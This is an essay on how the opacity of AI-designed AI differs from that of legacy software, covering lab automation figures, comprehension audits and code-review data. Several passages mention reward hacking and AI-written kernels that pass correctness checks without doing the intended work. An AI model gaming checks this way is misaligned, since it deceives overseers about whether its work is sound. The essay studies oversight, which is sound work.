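# How the opacity of AI-designed AI differs from the opacity of legacy software

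## What is being compared, and why

A legacy system is old software that an organisation still uses even though most of the people who built it have left and those who run it know little about how it works. Banks, government agencies and airlines have a great deal of this software, some of it written in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. Such software is opaque, meaning that the people responsible for it cannot explain its behaviour from its parts or predict from them what it will do. Opacity in this sense depends on who is looking, so the same code can be clear to the engineer who wrote it and opaque to the engineer who inherits it.

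AI-designed AI is an AI system whose code, training recipe, data or architecture came largely from other AI systems. The training recipe is the set of choices for turning an untrained network into a finished model, including what material to show it, in what order, which behaviour to reward and when to stop. The architecture is the layout of the network's computations. For most of the field's history, people made all of these choices. In 2026 the leading laboratories began to report that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software, do a large share of the work.

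The opacity of AI-designed AI worries people who think somebody ought to understand a powerful machine before the public depends on it. One reply is that the public already depends on legacy software that nobody understands, and it mostly works. Anyone who has to approve, insure or regulate an AI system needs to know how sound that reply is.

### The reassuring argument

In its strongest form, the argument begins with the programs that process salaries, pensions and airline bookings every day, which no current employee could fully explain. These programs sometimes fail, engineers find the fault or work around it, and service resumes. Since nobody understood the programs, the public's safety must have come from testing, backups, manual fallbacks, cautious changes and decades of use that exposed the worst faults. The owners of a system built by AI agents can use all of these protections too.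 So opacity by itself is no new reason for alarm, and critics who demand full understanding of AI are asking for something banks could not supply either.

A defender can go further and claim that AI-built systems are easier to examine than legacy software. The coding agent that wrote a program last week is still available to explain, test or rewrite it, whereas the programmer who wrote a bank's ledger in 1975 may be dead and her notes lost. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by a person. A company can also monitor an agent continuously, which human staff would not accept.

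The same paper offers a precedent from programming. Few programmers read the instructions their machines execute. They write in a high-level language, and a program called a compiler translates the text into machine instructions. Compilers let developers write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. According to the paper, compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems.

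The compiler is a good precedent, but it supports less than it seems to. A programmer who never reads machine code still understands the source program, and the compiler translates that program by rules its developers can inspect. A person can give a coding agent much less detail than a source program contains. *When AI builds itself*, a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes engineers who supply a goal and no longer need to supply the method. Someone who writes a one-paragraph goal understands that paragraph but may not understand any of the code the agent produces from it.

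An OpenAI developer who writes under the pseudonym "roon" puts it more bluntly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy" on understanding their own AI-generated code*, he expects many developers to admit before long that they no longer fully understand the code they submit. He also expects system failures that are harder to debug than usual, but that people will eventually fix. This prediction has no data behind it, and it assumes that people will notice failures and have time to repair them. That seems fair for a website that goes down, but less obviously so for a fault that produces plausible wrong answers.

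Together, the two sources supply the main parts of the argument, which are that unread code can be dependable, records can substitute for memory, and people repair what breaks. Neither source makes the whole argument. Roon predicts more trouble, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues list more ways automation could weaken oversight than reasons for reassurance.

### Where the comparison may break

Three differences between the old systems and the new could spoil the argument. At this stage they are only suspicions.

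The team that built a legacy program once understood it. They decided what each part should do and knew why, a kind of knowledge that the computer scientist Peter Naur called the theory of the program. That knowledge shaped the software before it faded. If AI agents write a program and nobody studies it, no person has ever understood it. Experience with legacy software shows that people can manage after losing their understanding of a program, but not whether they can manage as well when nobody ever had that understanding.

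The two also differ in how fast they change. Owners of legacy software often change it slowly because they are afraid to touch it. At Anthropic, by contrast, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The models are also replaced quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and identified three unreleased models whose training runs ended in July, in August to September, and in September to October. A service record, the history of a system's real use and its failures, belongs to a particular version, and at this pace versions may be replaced before they build up a long one.

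The last suspicion concerns checks, meaning the tests, reviews, benchmarks and monitors people use to accept or reject a system. A bank's programmers wrote their ledger to add up payments and then tested it. When a test failed, a programmer worked out the cause before changing the program. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model directly to raise its score, and a coding agent may rewrite a program hundreds of times until the score improves. If the same score later serves as the acceptance check, a pass is weaker evidence that the system works than it was for the ledger. In the worst case, the system has learned to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

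A system can have one of these features without the others. If an agent wrote code that nobody read, and the owner then left it alone for ten years, it would differ from a legacy program in its origin but hardly at all in its pace of change. An assessor therefore has to consider each feature separately.

### Opaque models and opaque design

People discussing AI opacity often conflate two things. A neural network computes with a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that nobody writes by hand. Training starts from more or less random weights, measures how badly the network does on some examples, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers know this procedure, but it doesn't tell them what calculation the finished weights perform. This was already true of models that people designed in every detail, before any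 AI agent wrote training code.

When AI agents design a model, people may also lose the knowledge of why it was designed that way. If a human-designed model turns out to flatter its users, its makers cannot read the cause off the weights, but they know why they chose the data and which behaviour they rewarded, and they can look for the cause there. If agents made those choices and no person kept track of them, the makers start without that knowledge too.

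| | Who made it | Who understood the code and recipe when it was new | What a person can read in the finished product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written code | Programmers | The programmers, each for their own part | All of it, given time |
| AI-written code | AI agents, on a person's instructions | Perhaps a reviewer, perhaps nobody | All of it, given time and a readable style |
| Human-designed model | People chose the code, data and recipe; training set the weights | The research team | The code and recipe; only a little of the weights |
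| AI-designed model | AI agents produced most of the code, data or recipe; training set the weights | Perhaps a few supervisors, perhaps nobody | The code and recipe, given time; only a little of the weights |

Legacy software belongs in the top row, as human-designed code that is now decades old. An argument that moves directly from that row to the bottom one changes two things at once, replacing code with weights and human design with AI design. The rows in between change one at a time, so they help show where the precedent stops holding. For instance, the complaint that nobody understands neural networks applies to both human-designed and AI-designed models, and would apply even if people still wrote all the code. The worry about AI design extends even to ordinary code that anybody could read.

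Anthropic counts code as good only if another engineer can understand it and build on it. It says many of its staff judged Claude's code worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Yet the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. One employee describes days when everything breaks for reasons they cannot see, and adds, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." On this evidence, the opacity of AI-written code in 2026 comes mostly from people not having enough time to read it, and much less from anything strange in the code. That could change if agents that optimize code for speed drift away from human styles, as chess and Go programs did once they trained against themselves.

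### How much of AI research AI does

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code it merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This counts the lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure describes new code, not all the code in use. It also includes new code from across the codebase, products included, so it does not show how much of the code behind any one model Claude wrote.

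Research is harder to count. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's September figure, but the word "leads" needs careful reading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), whose authors include Anthropic and OpenAI staff, describes the measure as the proportion of research and development work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. That proportion rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

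OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can take on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days, while people direct the work. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Over the preceding six months, though, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities.

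OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, is a follow-up with data to October that gives the share of tasks agents complete on their own. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work, with agents succeeding alone in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

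Less public information is available about Google. The company has said that AI generates half of its new code (cited in Chan, Padarath and colleagues) and that it uses AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task" (quoted in Chan, Winter and colleagues).

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes evidence on the automation of AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases. The companies also use AI to grade some of the work. A Claude model judges whether Anthropic's coding sessions succeeded, and OpenAI's September report relied on an AI classifier for its success rates.

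The main outside check is METR's study, published on 5 November. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that researchers used AI mainly as an assistant and remained in control. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish relays METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can verify little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam interprets internal data from OpenAI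 and Google as a sign that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest. He largely leaves out Anthropic because it has not released equally detailed data.

By late 2026, AI-written code is the norm in at least one leading laboratory, and under the definition above, its newest models may already count as AI-designed because of their code alone. But people still appear to make the most important decisions about the recipe, which puts current models somewhere between the last two rows of the table.

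None of these figures measures understanding. Chan, Padarath and colleagues define oversight as having two parts: an actor understands the research process, and exercises informed control over it. "High-level supervision" describes control. A manager can approve a plan, read a summary and stop a run without being able to say why the method works. There are also small signs that one of the ordinary ways understanding spreads is weakening. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers brought broken experiments to colleagues. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The experiments may well get fixed faster, but fewer people explain the systems to one another.

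### Three invented systems

The comparison uses three invented systems as examples. They fill every row of the table except the one for the human-designed model.

The payments program is human-written code that adds up a bank's outgoing payments every night. It has run 10,000 times over a little more than 27 years, and nobody knows of a wrong total. The people who wrote it have retired. The present team can start it, stop it and restore it from a backup, but cannot explain several of its parts.

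The kernel, a short, heavily tuned program that performs one calculation on an AI chip, is written by AI. An agent writes many candidates, a fixed set of tests compares their output with that of a slow reference program, and every two weeks the company installs the fastest candidate that passes, without anyone reading it. Anthropic runs a similar test on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not translate into faster training of real models.

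The successor model is an AI-designed model that a laboratory wants to release to the public. AI agents developed most of its training recipe by proposing changes, running the experiments and keeping the changes that raised the scores. People set the goal, read summaries and approved the final training run. This goes beyond anything a laboratory has documented, but it is not far-fetched. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000.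 However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

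## Finding out whether anyone ever understood the system

The argument from legacy software works only if old programs and AI-designed systems are opaque in the same way. Whether they are depends on what the original programmers knew about their programs and whether anyone has ever known as much about the AI-designed systems.

Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that programmers' main product is the understanding they build as they work, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

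### What the theory of a program contains

A programmer who has the theory of a program can name the real-world activity that any part of the code handles. For any real-world activity, she can also point to the code that handles it or explain why the program leaves it out. She can justify each part of the code. Design rules may help her, but she has to judge whether they suit this program. She can also respond to a demand for a change, because she sees how the new demand resembles something the program already does.

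Most of the argument rests on this ability to make changes. There are usually many ways to change a program that all produce the right output. Some extend the original design, while others only patch it, and after enough patches the program becomes very hard to change. To tell a good change from a bad one, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program can already do. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this resemblance, just as none captures the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. If he is right, documentation can never contain the whole theory.

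His main evidence is a story about two teams. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. Group A handed over the annotated program text, full documentation and extensive written discussion of the design, and agreed to give advice in person. Group B then sent over its ideas for adding the new features. In several major cases, group B made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that the documentation discussed at length, and instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

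With that help, group B got the compiler it wanted. Other programmers in its organisation then took over the compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that additions of many kinds had made it ineffective.

Naur also describes a system for monitoring factory production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it full time since the design stage. They relied on their own knowledge and the annotated code, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran individual installations had documentation and full guidance from the producer, yet regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

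Two stories are weak evidence for such a general claim. Naur complains in the same article that nobody had tested programming methods with controlled experiments, yet he offers no experiment for his own view. The compiler story is still hard to dismiss, because group B was motivated and had full documentation but missed things that the documents discussed at length.

Naur says a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results. The loss becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Naur called rebuilding the theory "revival" and considered it strictly impossible from documentation alone.

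The bank's payments program is dead by this definition, yet it has added up the payments correctly every night. Naur's account therefore gives considerable support to people who find the legacy precedent reassuring, because software can keep working after no one understands it anymore, at least as long as nobody needs it to do anything new.

### Whether anyone understood the whole of a legacy system

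Some legacy systems may never have had a team that understood all of the system. Naur mentions a study of a large commercial system whose project employed 500 programmers, and objects that the study doesn't show how they divided the design decisions. Probably none of the 500 could have explained the entire system.

Philosophers of science have faced the same problem, since no scientist understands all of science. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) accept that a group can understand something that no single member fully grasps, because members rely on one another for the parts they don't understand. They also recognize that people could abuse this idea, since a group's understanding is empty if no member has to grasp anything. They therefore require that people collectively understand the parts and that the community as a whole can check and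 contest the result.

By that standard, people understood a large legacy system if somebody could explain each part and somebody, not necessarily the same person, could explain how the parts fitted together. Many systems probably fell short of this from the start, especially where one team's work met another's. Later patches made things worse. Whoever wrote a patch presumably knew what it was for, but after ten years of patches there may have been nobody whose theory covered all of group B's compiler. An assessor who compares an AI system with a bank ledger that one team fully understood is applying a standard that banks never met.

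A difference remains after this correction. Heidari and Mohseni consider the objection that science loses understanding all the time, since few researchers could compute by hand what their statistical software computes. They reply that in such cases the understanding usually passed to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers, whom anyone could question. AI can take over a task and leave no one with the understanding that the task used to require. It can also take over the checking through which people would have noticed errors. Even in a badly patched legacy program, a person once had a reason to write each piece, but that may not be true of every piece of an AI-designed system.

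### AI-made designs that people may not have understood

The simplest case is ordinary code that an agent wrote and nobody studied. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product that an OpenAI team built over five months without writing any of it by hand. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the application, its tests, its documentation and its internal tools. The product had daily users inside the company and testers outside it, and Lopopolo estimates that it took about a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. A competent programmer could presumably read all of this code. Someone may have read it even though nobody wrote it by hand, so an assessor has to ask separately whether anyone wrote the code and whether anyone read it.

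There are signs that people at the laboratories read less code than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also quotes roon, who thinks that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are individual remarks and don't show how common the change is. Where they are accurate, though, the missing understanding is fairly easy to get. Someone has to read the code, and the agent that wrote it can offer an explanation, though that explanation may not be reliable.

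Other AI-written code would take a specialist to explain. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) announced test results for the company's first custom chip for running finished models. Shan, Xie and Nanos visited the company's laboratory and report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) that the chip's kernels resemble assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, and that some run to about 3,000 lines. People were closely involved in writing the early kernels, but a stronger internal version of Codex later did more of the work. When OpenAI benchmarked a DeepSeek model on the chip, it had no kernels for one of the model's calculations. Codex wrote them quickly without the kernel engineers intervening.

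Jon Peddie Research reports that selected AI-written blocks ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than the existing human-written versions. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that in one test, performance rose from 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. Both sets of figures appear to come from OpenAI.

The chip's design makes such kernels harder to reason about. On most AI chips, software moves data into place explicitly. Jalapeño's cores instead fetch data from memory before they need it, and a good kernel must ensure it arrives on time. Shan and colleagues call this less predictable, and they expect Codex to find the best arrangement from detailed timing traces with little human help. An engineer reading a finished kernel might follow every instruction and still not know why this order of fetches is fast and a similar one is slow.

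OpenAI tests the kernels with correctness checks and a custom sanitizer, a tool that watches a program for errors such as misuse of memory. Shan and colleagues also confirmed that models score about the same on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, whether they run on this chip or on Nvidia's. A kernel can pass all of these checks even if no person could explain it. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* also reports that AI-written kernels sometimes pass correctness checks without doing the intended work.

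The published accounts show that OpenAI could get fast, working kernels without first needing a person to understand them. They don't show that its engineers can't explain those kernels. In Tom's Hardware's *'This is how AI should be used'*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, repeatedly stresses the talented engineers who guided the AI. An engineer who never had to step in may also have studied the result afterwards.

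In some designs there is no program text to read. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and changes its behaviour according to a learning rule, which researchers normally write as a formula. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a machine search for the rule. A second neural network set the targets towards which each agent updated, and the researchers adjusted that network across many agents and environments so that the agents earned more reward. The resulting rule beat all existing rules on a standard benchmark of Atari video games.

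The researchers understand the search, but the rule it found consists of the second network's weights. Anyone who wants to know why the rule works has to experiment on it, as they would on a trained model. People can normally read a training recipe, given time, but if the recipe includes a learned rule like this, part of it is opaque before the new model's training begins.

Machine search can also produce readable programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to score them. One program it found helps decide which machine in Google's data centres should take a waiting job. The program is a short function of the processor capacity and memory that the job needs and that the machine has free. Google reports that it recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google preferred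 it to a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. Whoever sets up a search therefore has some choice about opacity, because they can restrict the search to designs that people can read. The choice will be harder when an opaque design performs better.

### The compiler objection

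Almost nobody reads the machine code that compilers produce, but compilers generate it from source code that programmers understand, using rules that developers can inspect. The programming language's definition also determines what the compiled program must do. If a correct source program adds two numbers and the compiled version adds them wrongly, the compiler has a bug, whatever anyone intended. Developers can trace the bug to a rule, and fixing that rule corrects the translation of every program that depends on it.

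A request in English has no such fixed meaning, so two very different programs may both satisfy it, and only someone who knows what the person wanted can choose between them. The agent also doesn't follow translation rules that anyone could inspect, so engineers who find a mistake in one program learn little about where to look for mistakes in others.

The objection is strongest for kernels. A slow reference program can specify what a fast kernel must compute, apart from small rounding differences, so the kernel has a defined meaning even if an agent wrote it. OpenAI uses the language Gluon for Jalapeño's kernels, and according to Shan and colleagues, Gluon allows provably correct conversions between different arrangements of data on the chip. But each new kernel still needs its own checks, because the agent, unlike a dependable translator, may get one kernel right and the next one wrong.

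A similar question arose in mathematics when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map. They used a computer to check more cases than a person could survey, and mathematicians debated whether the two had proved the theorem or merely shown it to be true. According to Heidari and Mohseni, mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its overall strategy and could understand the program that checked the cases. An AI-written proof may have no strategy that any person understands, even if a proof-checking program certifies every step. Heidari and Mohseni would call such a result verified but not yet understood.

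An organisation can sometimes have good grounds for relying on a system it cannot explain. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, because they had evidence that it did. This example supports those who cite legacy software as a precedent for accepting opaque AI-designed AI. But the grounds have to come from trials or use, and an organisation that has them should not claim to understand the system as well.

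### Testing whether people understand

People can approve a piece of AI research without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose a comprehension audit, an oral examination to find out whether the people responsible for the research understood what they approved. Each audit covers one contribution, such as a new dataset, a change to the training recipe, or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it, however much of it AI did.

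The auditors choose a contribution and study it without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram, and question the contributors for perhaps ninety minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer for them. They have to show that they understood the work when they approved it. At least one person in the room must be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody needs to know everything. The team behind a large legacy system could have met much the same collective standard when the system was new.

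The contributors need a deep understanding of the architecture and design, the software's behaviour, and the process, including why they made each change. Good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results is enough. They don't have to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour beyond what the industry in general understands.

The audit ends in a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas, or gaps that opened when an expert left, and comes with a deadline for closing them. After a failure, the company must pause all releases, including internal ones, of any system that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problems. A whole unit can lose its authority to release anything after repeated failures.

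Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grades with two fictional cases, which they produced with an Anthropic model and then edited. In one, a team has built a tool that runs many versions of an experiment and automatically promotes the best. The team lead explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a run that stops early, the lead answers that the tool leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague checks the code and finds that the tool fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could outrank a finished one. Nobody knows whether that has ever happened. The team fails, although a reviewer had approved every change and all the automated tests had passed.

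In the other case, an engineer sees a strange benchmark result, repeats the run, gets a normal result and reports only the second. When questioned, he admits that he can't justify leaving out the first. His team passes because, although he made an error of scientific judgement, he knows what he did and can discuss what was wrong with it.

An assessor could also describe a plausible new requirement and ask the contributors where they would build it in and what it might break. This would make the examination harder to pass without understanding the system. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors ask what a contribution does, why it was designed that way, how it fails and how it has changed. Group B, with all its documents, could probably have answered many such questions about group A's compiler. Its members revealed what they were missing only when they had to design a change.

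Excluding model internals makes the audit feasible, because no team could pass otherwise. It also limits what a pass means, since a team may be able to justify every choice in a recipe and have no idea why the finished model flatters its users. For AI-designed AI, this exclusion is mostly right because it separates the new problem of unexplained design from the older problem of unexplained weights. A learned rule like the one Oh and colleagues found would be hard to classify. It is part of the recipe, which the team must understand deeply, but it is also a set of weights, which the team could claim as model internals. The proposal does not settle this case, so an assessor should find out how the laboratory has classified the rule.

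Auditors cannot examine everything, so they sample. If a fraction p of contributions would fail and the auditors pick n at random, all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the auditors find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 as a modest quarterly budget. If p is 5%, a 99% chance takes 90 audits.

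A laboratory can pass every audit and still have contributions that would fail. If one in ten would fail, 17 random audits would all pass about 17% of the time. The calculation also assumes that an audit catches every failure. If well-rehearsed teams bluff their way through half the audits they should fail, the 99% drops to about 90%.

Nobody has yet tried the method at a laboratory. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about three months, 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that a pilot with no failures would be ambiguous, because the staff might understand their work well or the audit might be bad at detecting gaps in their understanding.

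### What code review can and cannot show

Until auditors hold such examinations, the best available evidence about understanding is indirect. Programmers have traditionally come to understand one another's work by reviewing it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore studied reviews in 2,135 repositories of public AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents came into use, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. A pull request is a proposed change that others can comment on before it becomes part of the program.

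They identified AI work from the traces that some coding tools leave, such as a signature in the description of a change. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such traces. They put 42 accounts in a separate category because each had 300 or more pull requests accepted in a single quarter, which suggests heavy automation of some kind.

| Source of the pull request | Share with a human review, early 2024 | Share with a human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
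|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

For work without detected AI use, the share of changes that received a review stayed near 80% while comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, so tracking only the review rate would have missed the decline. The review rate for high-volume accounts fell much further, although in a fixed set of active repositories it was 44% in June 2026. Weighting repositories by their number of contributors eliminates the gap between work with and without AI.

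Judging by the monthly figures, reviewers' attention probably fell less than the drop in comments per line suggests. In early 2024, a reviewed pull request without detected AI use had about 370 changed lines and 1.4 comments. By June 2026, it had about 600 lines and 1.1 comments, so the greater length accounts for most of the fall in comments per line. Some of the extra lines may be in generated files that nobody would read anyway, since the study counts those too. Because some AI tools leave no trace, these pull requests must also include some AI-written code.

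Comments are also a poor proxy for understanding, because a reviewer may understand a change perfectly and have nothing to add. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and want auditors to use such figures only to decide where to look more closely.

An experiment gives more direct evidence that people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin had developers learn a new programming library, randomly assigning them to work with or without AI help. Bodkin and colleagues quote the paper's finding that AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, without a significant gain in efficiency on average. Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to weaker programmers choosing to use AI.

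The result applies most clearly to people who are new to something. A senior engineer who directs agents on a system she already knows may lose much less. But staff at an AI laboratory often work with methods that are new to everyone, and they would have to read or debug unfamiliar code when an agent's work goes wrong. The experiment gives assessors a reason not to assume that people understand a system just because they were present while an agent built it.

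### Applying the test to the three systems

The bank's current team would fail an audit of the payments program, since nobody on it can explain several of the parts. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that a team should reasonably be able to recover its understanding of an important system within two months of an expert leaving, and this team has failed to do so in far longer. To find out whether anyone ever understood the program, the assessor would check old design papers and the history of changes, and talk to the retired programmers. The assessor would probably find that the original programmers understood it part by part, and that understanding was weakest where the parts met and in any patches added after the original team had gone.

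No person has ever understood the kernel that the company installs every two weeks. The company's engineers may know exactly what the kernel should compute, because the slow reference program defines that, and they can explain how they choose the winning candidate. But they couldn't describe how the code behaves in unusual cases or why it is fast, and the audit requires deep understanding of how software behaves. A sensible company would ask the auditors to examine the reference program, the tests and the rule for installing a winner, all of which people can still explain. Passing that audit would show that the engineers understand the procedure for accepting kernels, but it wouldn't explain the current kernel.

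The people responsible for the successor model would do worst. Since they read the agents' summaries, they might show reasonable familiarity with the main findings. But if an auditor asked why the agents mixed the data in those proportions, why they changed the reward halfway through, and which alternatives they tried and dropped, the supervisors could answer only that the scores went up. That fails the requirement for deep understanding of design and process. The exclusion of model internals doesn't help them, because none of these questions is about the weights. The agents may have logged a reason for every choice, but no person ever combined those reasons into a theory of the recipe. The laboratory therefore has no former colleague who could explain it, whereas the bank could at least try telephoning a retired programmer.

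## Rebuilding understanding that is missing

Calling a retired programmer is one of several ways to find out why an old program does what it does. Naur thought nobody could rebuild a program's theory from documents alone, but an assessor seldom needs the whole theory. The assessor may only need to know what one routine is for, or whether one kind of failure can happen. How hard that is to find out depends largely on whether anyone had a purpose in mind when the system took shape.

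### What makes old code recoverable

Suppose an engineer on the bank's team finds a line in the payments program that delays some payments by a day, based on an unexplained table of dates. She notices that the dates are public holidays, when banks don't settle payments. If the table is there to account for holidays, it should list every holiday in the years it covers, and it should have gained an entry when the government declared an extra one. She can check both. The change history may also show who added the entry and when.

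She can work this out because a person made the table for a reason that comes from a world she also lives in. Programmers name variables after real things, group related steps together and leave notes for colleagues. The laws and contracts of the time show what the program had to do, and former staff can correct a wrong guess. Any of these clues can mislead, since names go out of date and programmers make mistakes. Even then, it helps to know the program's purpose. If the program pays someone twice on 29 February, the engineer can call it a bug without knowing what the programmer was thinking.

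Human limitations also make a design easier for others to understand later. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, points out that an engineer who wanted to design a chip without simplifying anything would have to track the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it, which nobody can do on paper. Designers therefore divide a system into parts that they can understand individually, restrict how the parts affect one another, and repeat the process at higher levels. Programmers do much the same. Years of patches blur the divisions but rarely remove them, so someone who investigates the program decades later can still study one part at a time, as the original designers had to.

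### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what an automatic search would produce without those restrictions. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made up of small units called cells. Settings in memory determine each cell's function and connections. A string of 1,800 bits configured 100 cells in one corner of the chip.

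The circuit had to distinguish tones of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second by producing a steady 5 volts for one and zero for the other. This would have been trivial with a clock, but the cells had none. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times as long. Many people told Thompson it couldn't work.

A computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by recombining and randomly altering strings, favouring those with high scores. None of the first 50 circuits could do any part of the task, but by about generation 4,100 the best one did it without visible error. The run took two to three weeks,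 during which Thompson worked on something else.

He then tried to find out which cells mattered. Tracing the wiring back from the output ruled out about half the circuit. Next, a program picked cells at random, held each at a constant value, and left it that way if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no path to the output through the wiring. Holding one of them constant severely disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used that value. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

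The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip had been at about 31°C during the search, give or take five degrees, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones was no longer steady. The circuit's only time reference was the physical behaviour of its own components, which varies with temperature. When he loaded the same settings into another corner of the same chip, the best circuit's score fell by about 7%, although another hundred generations of search restored perfect performance.

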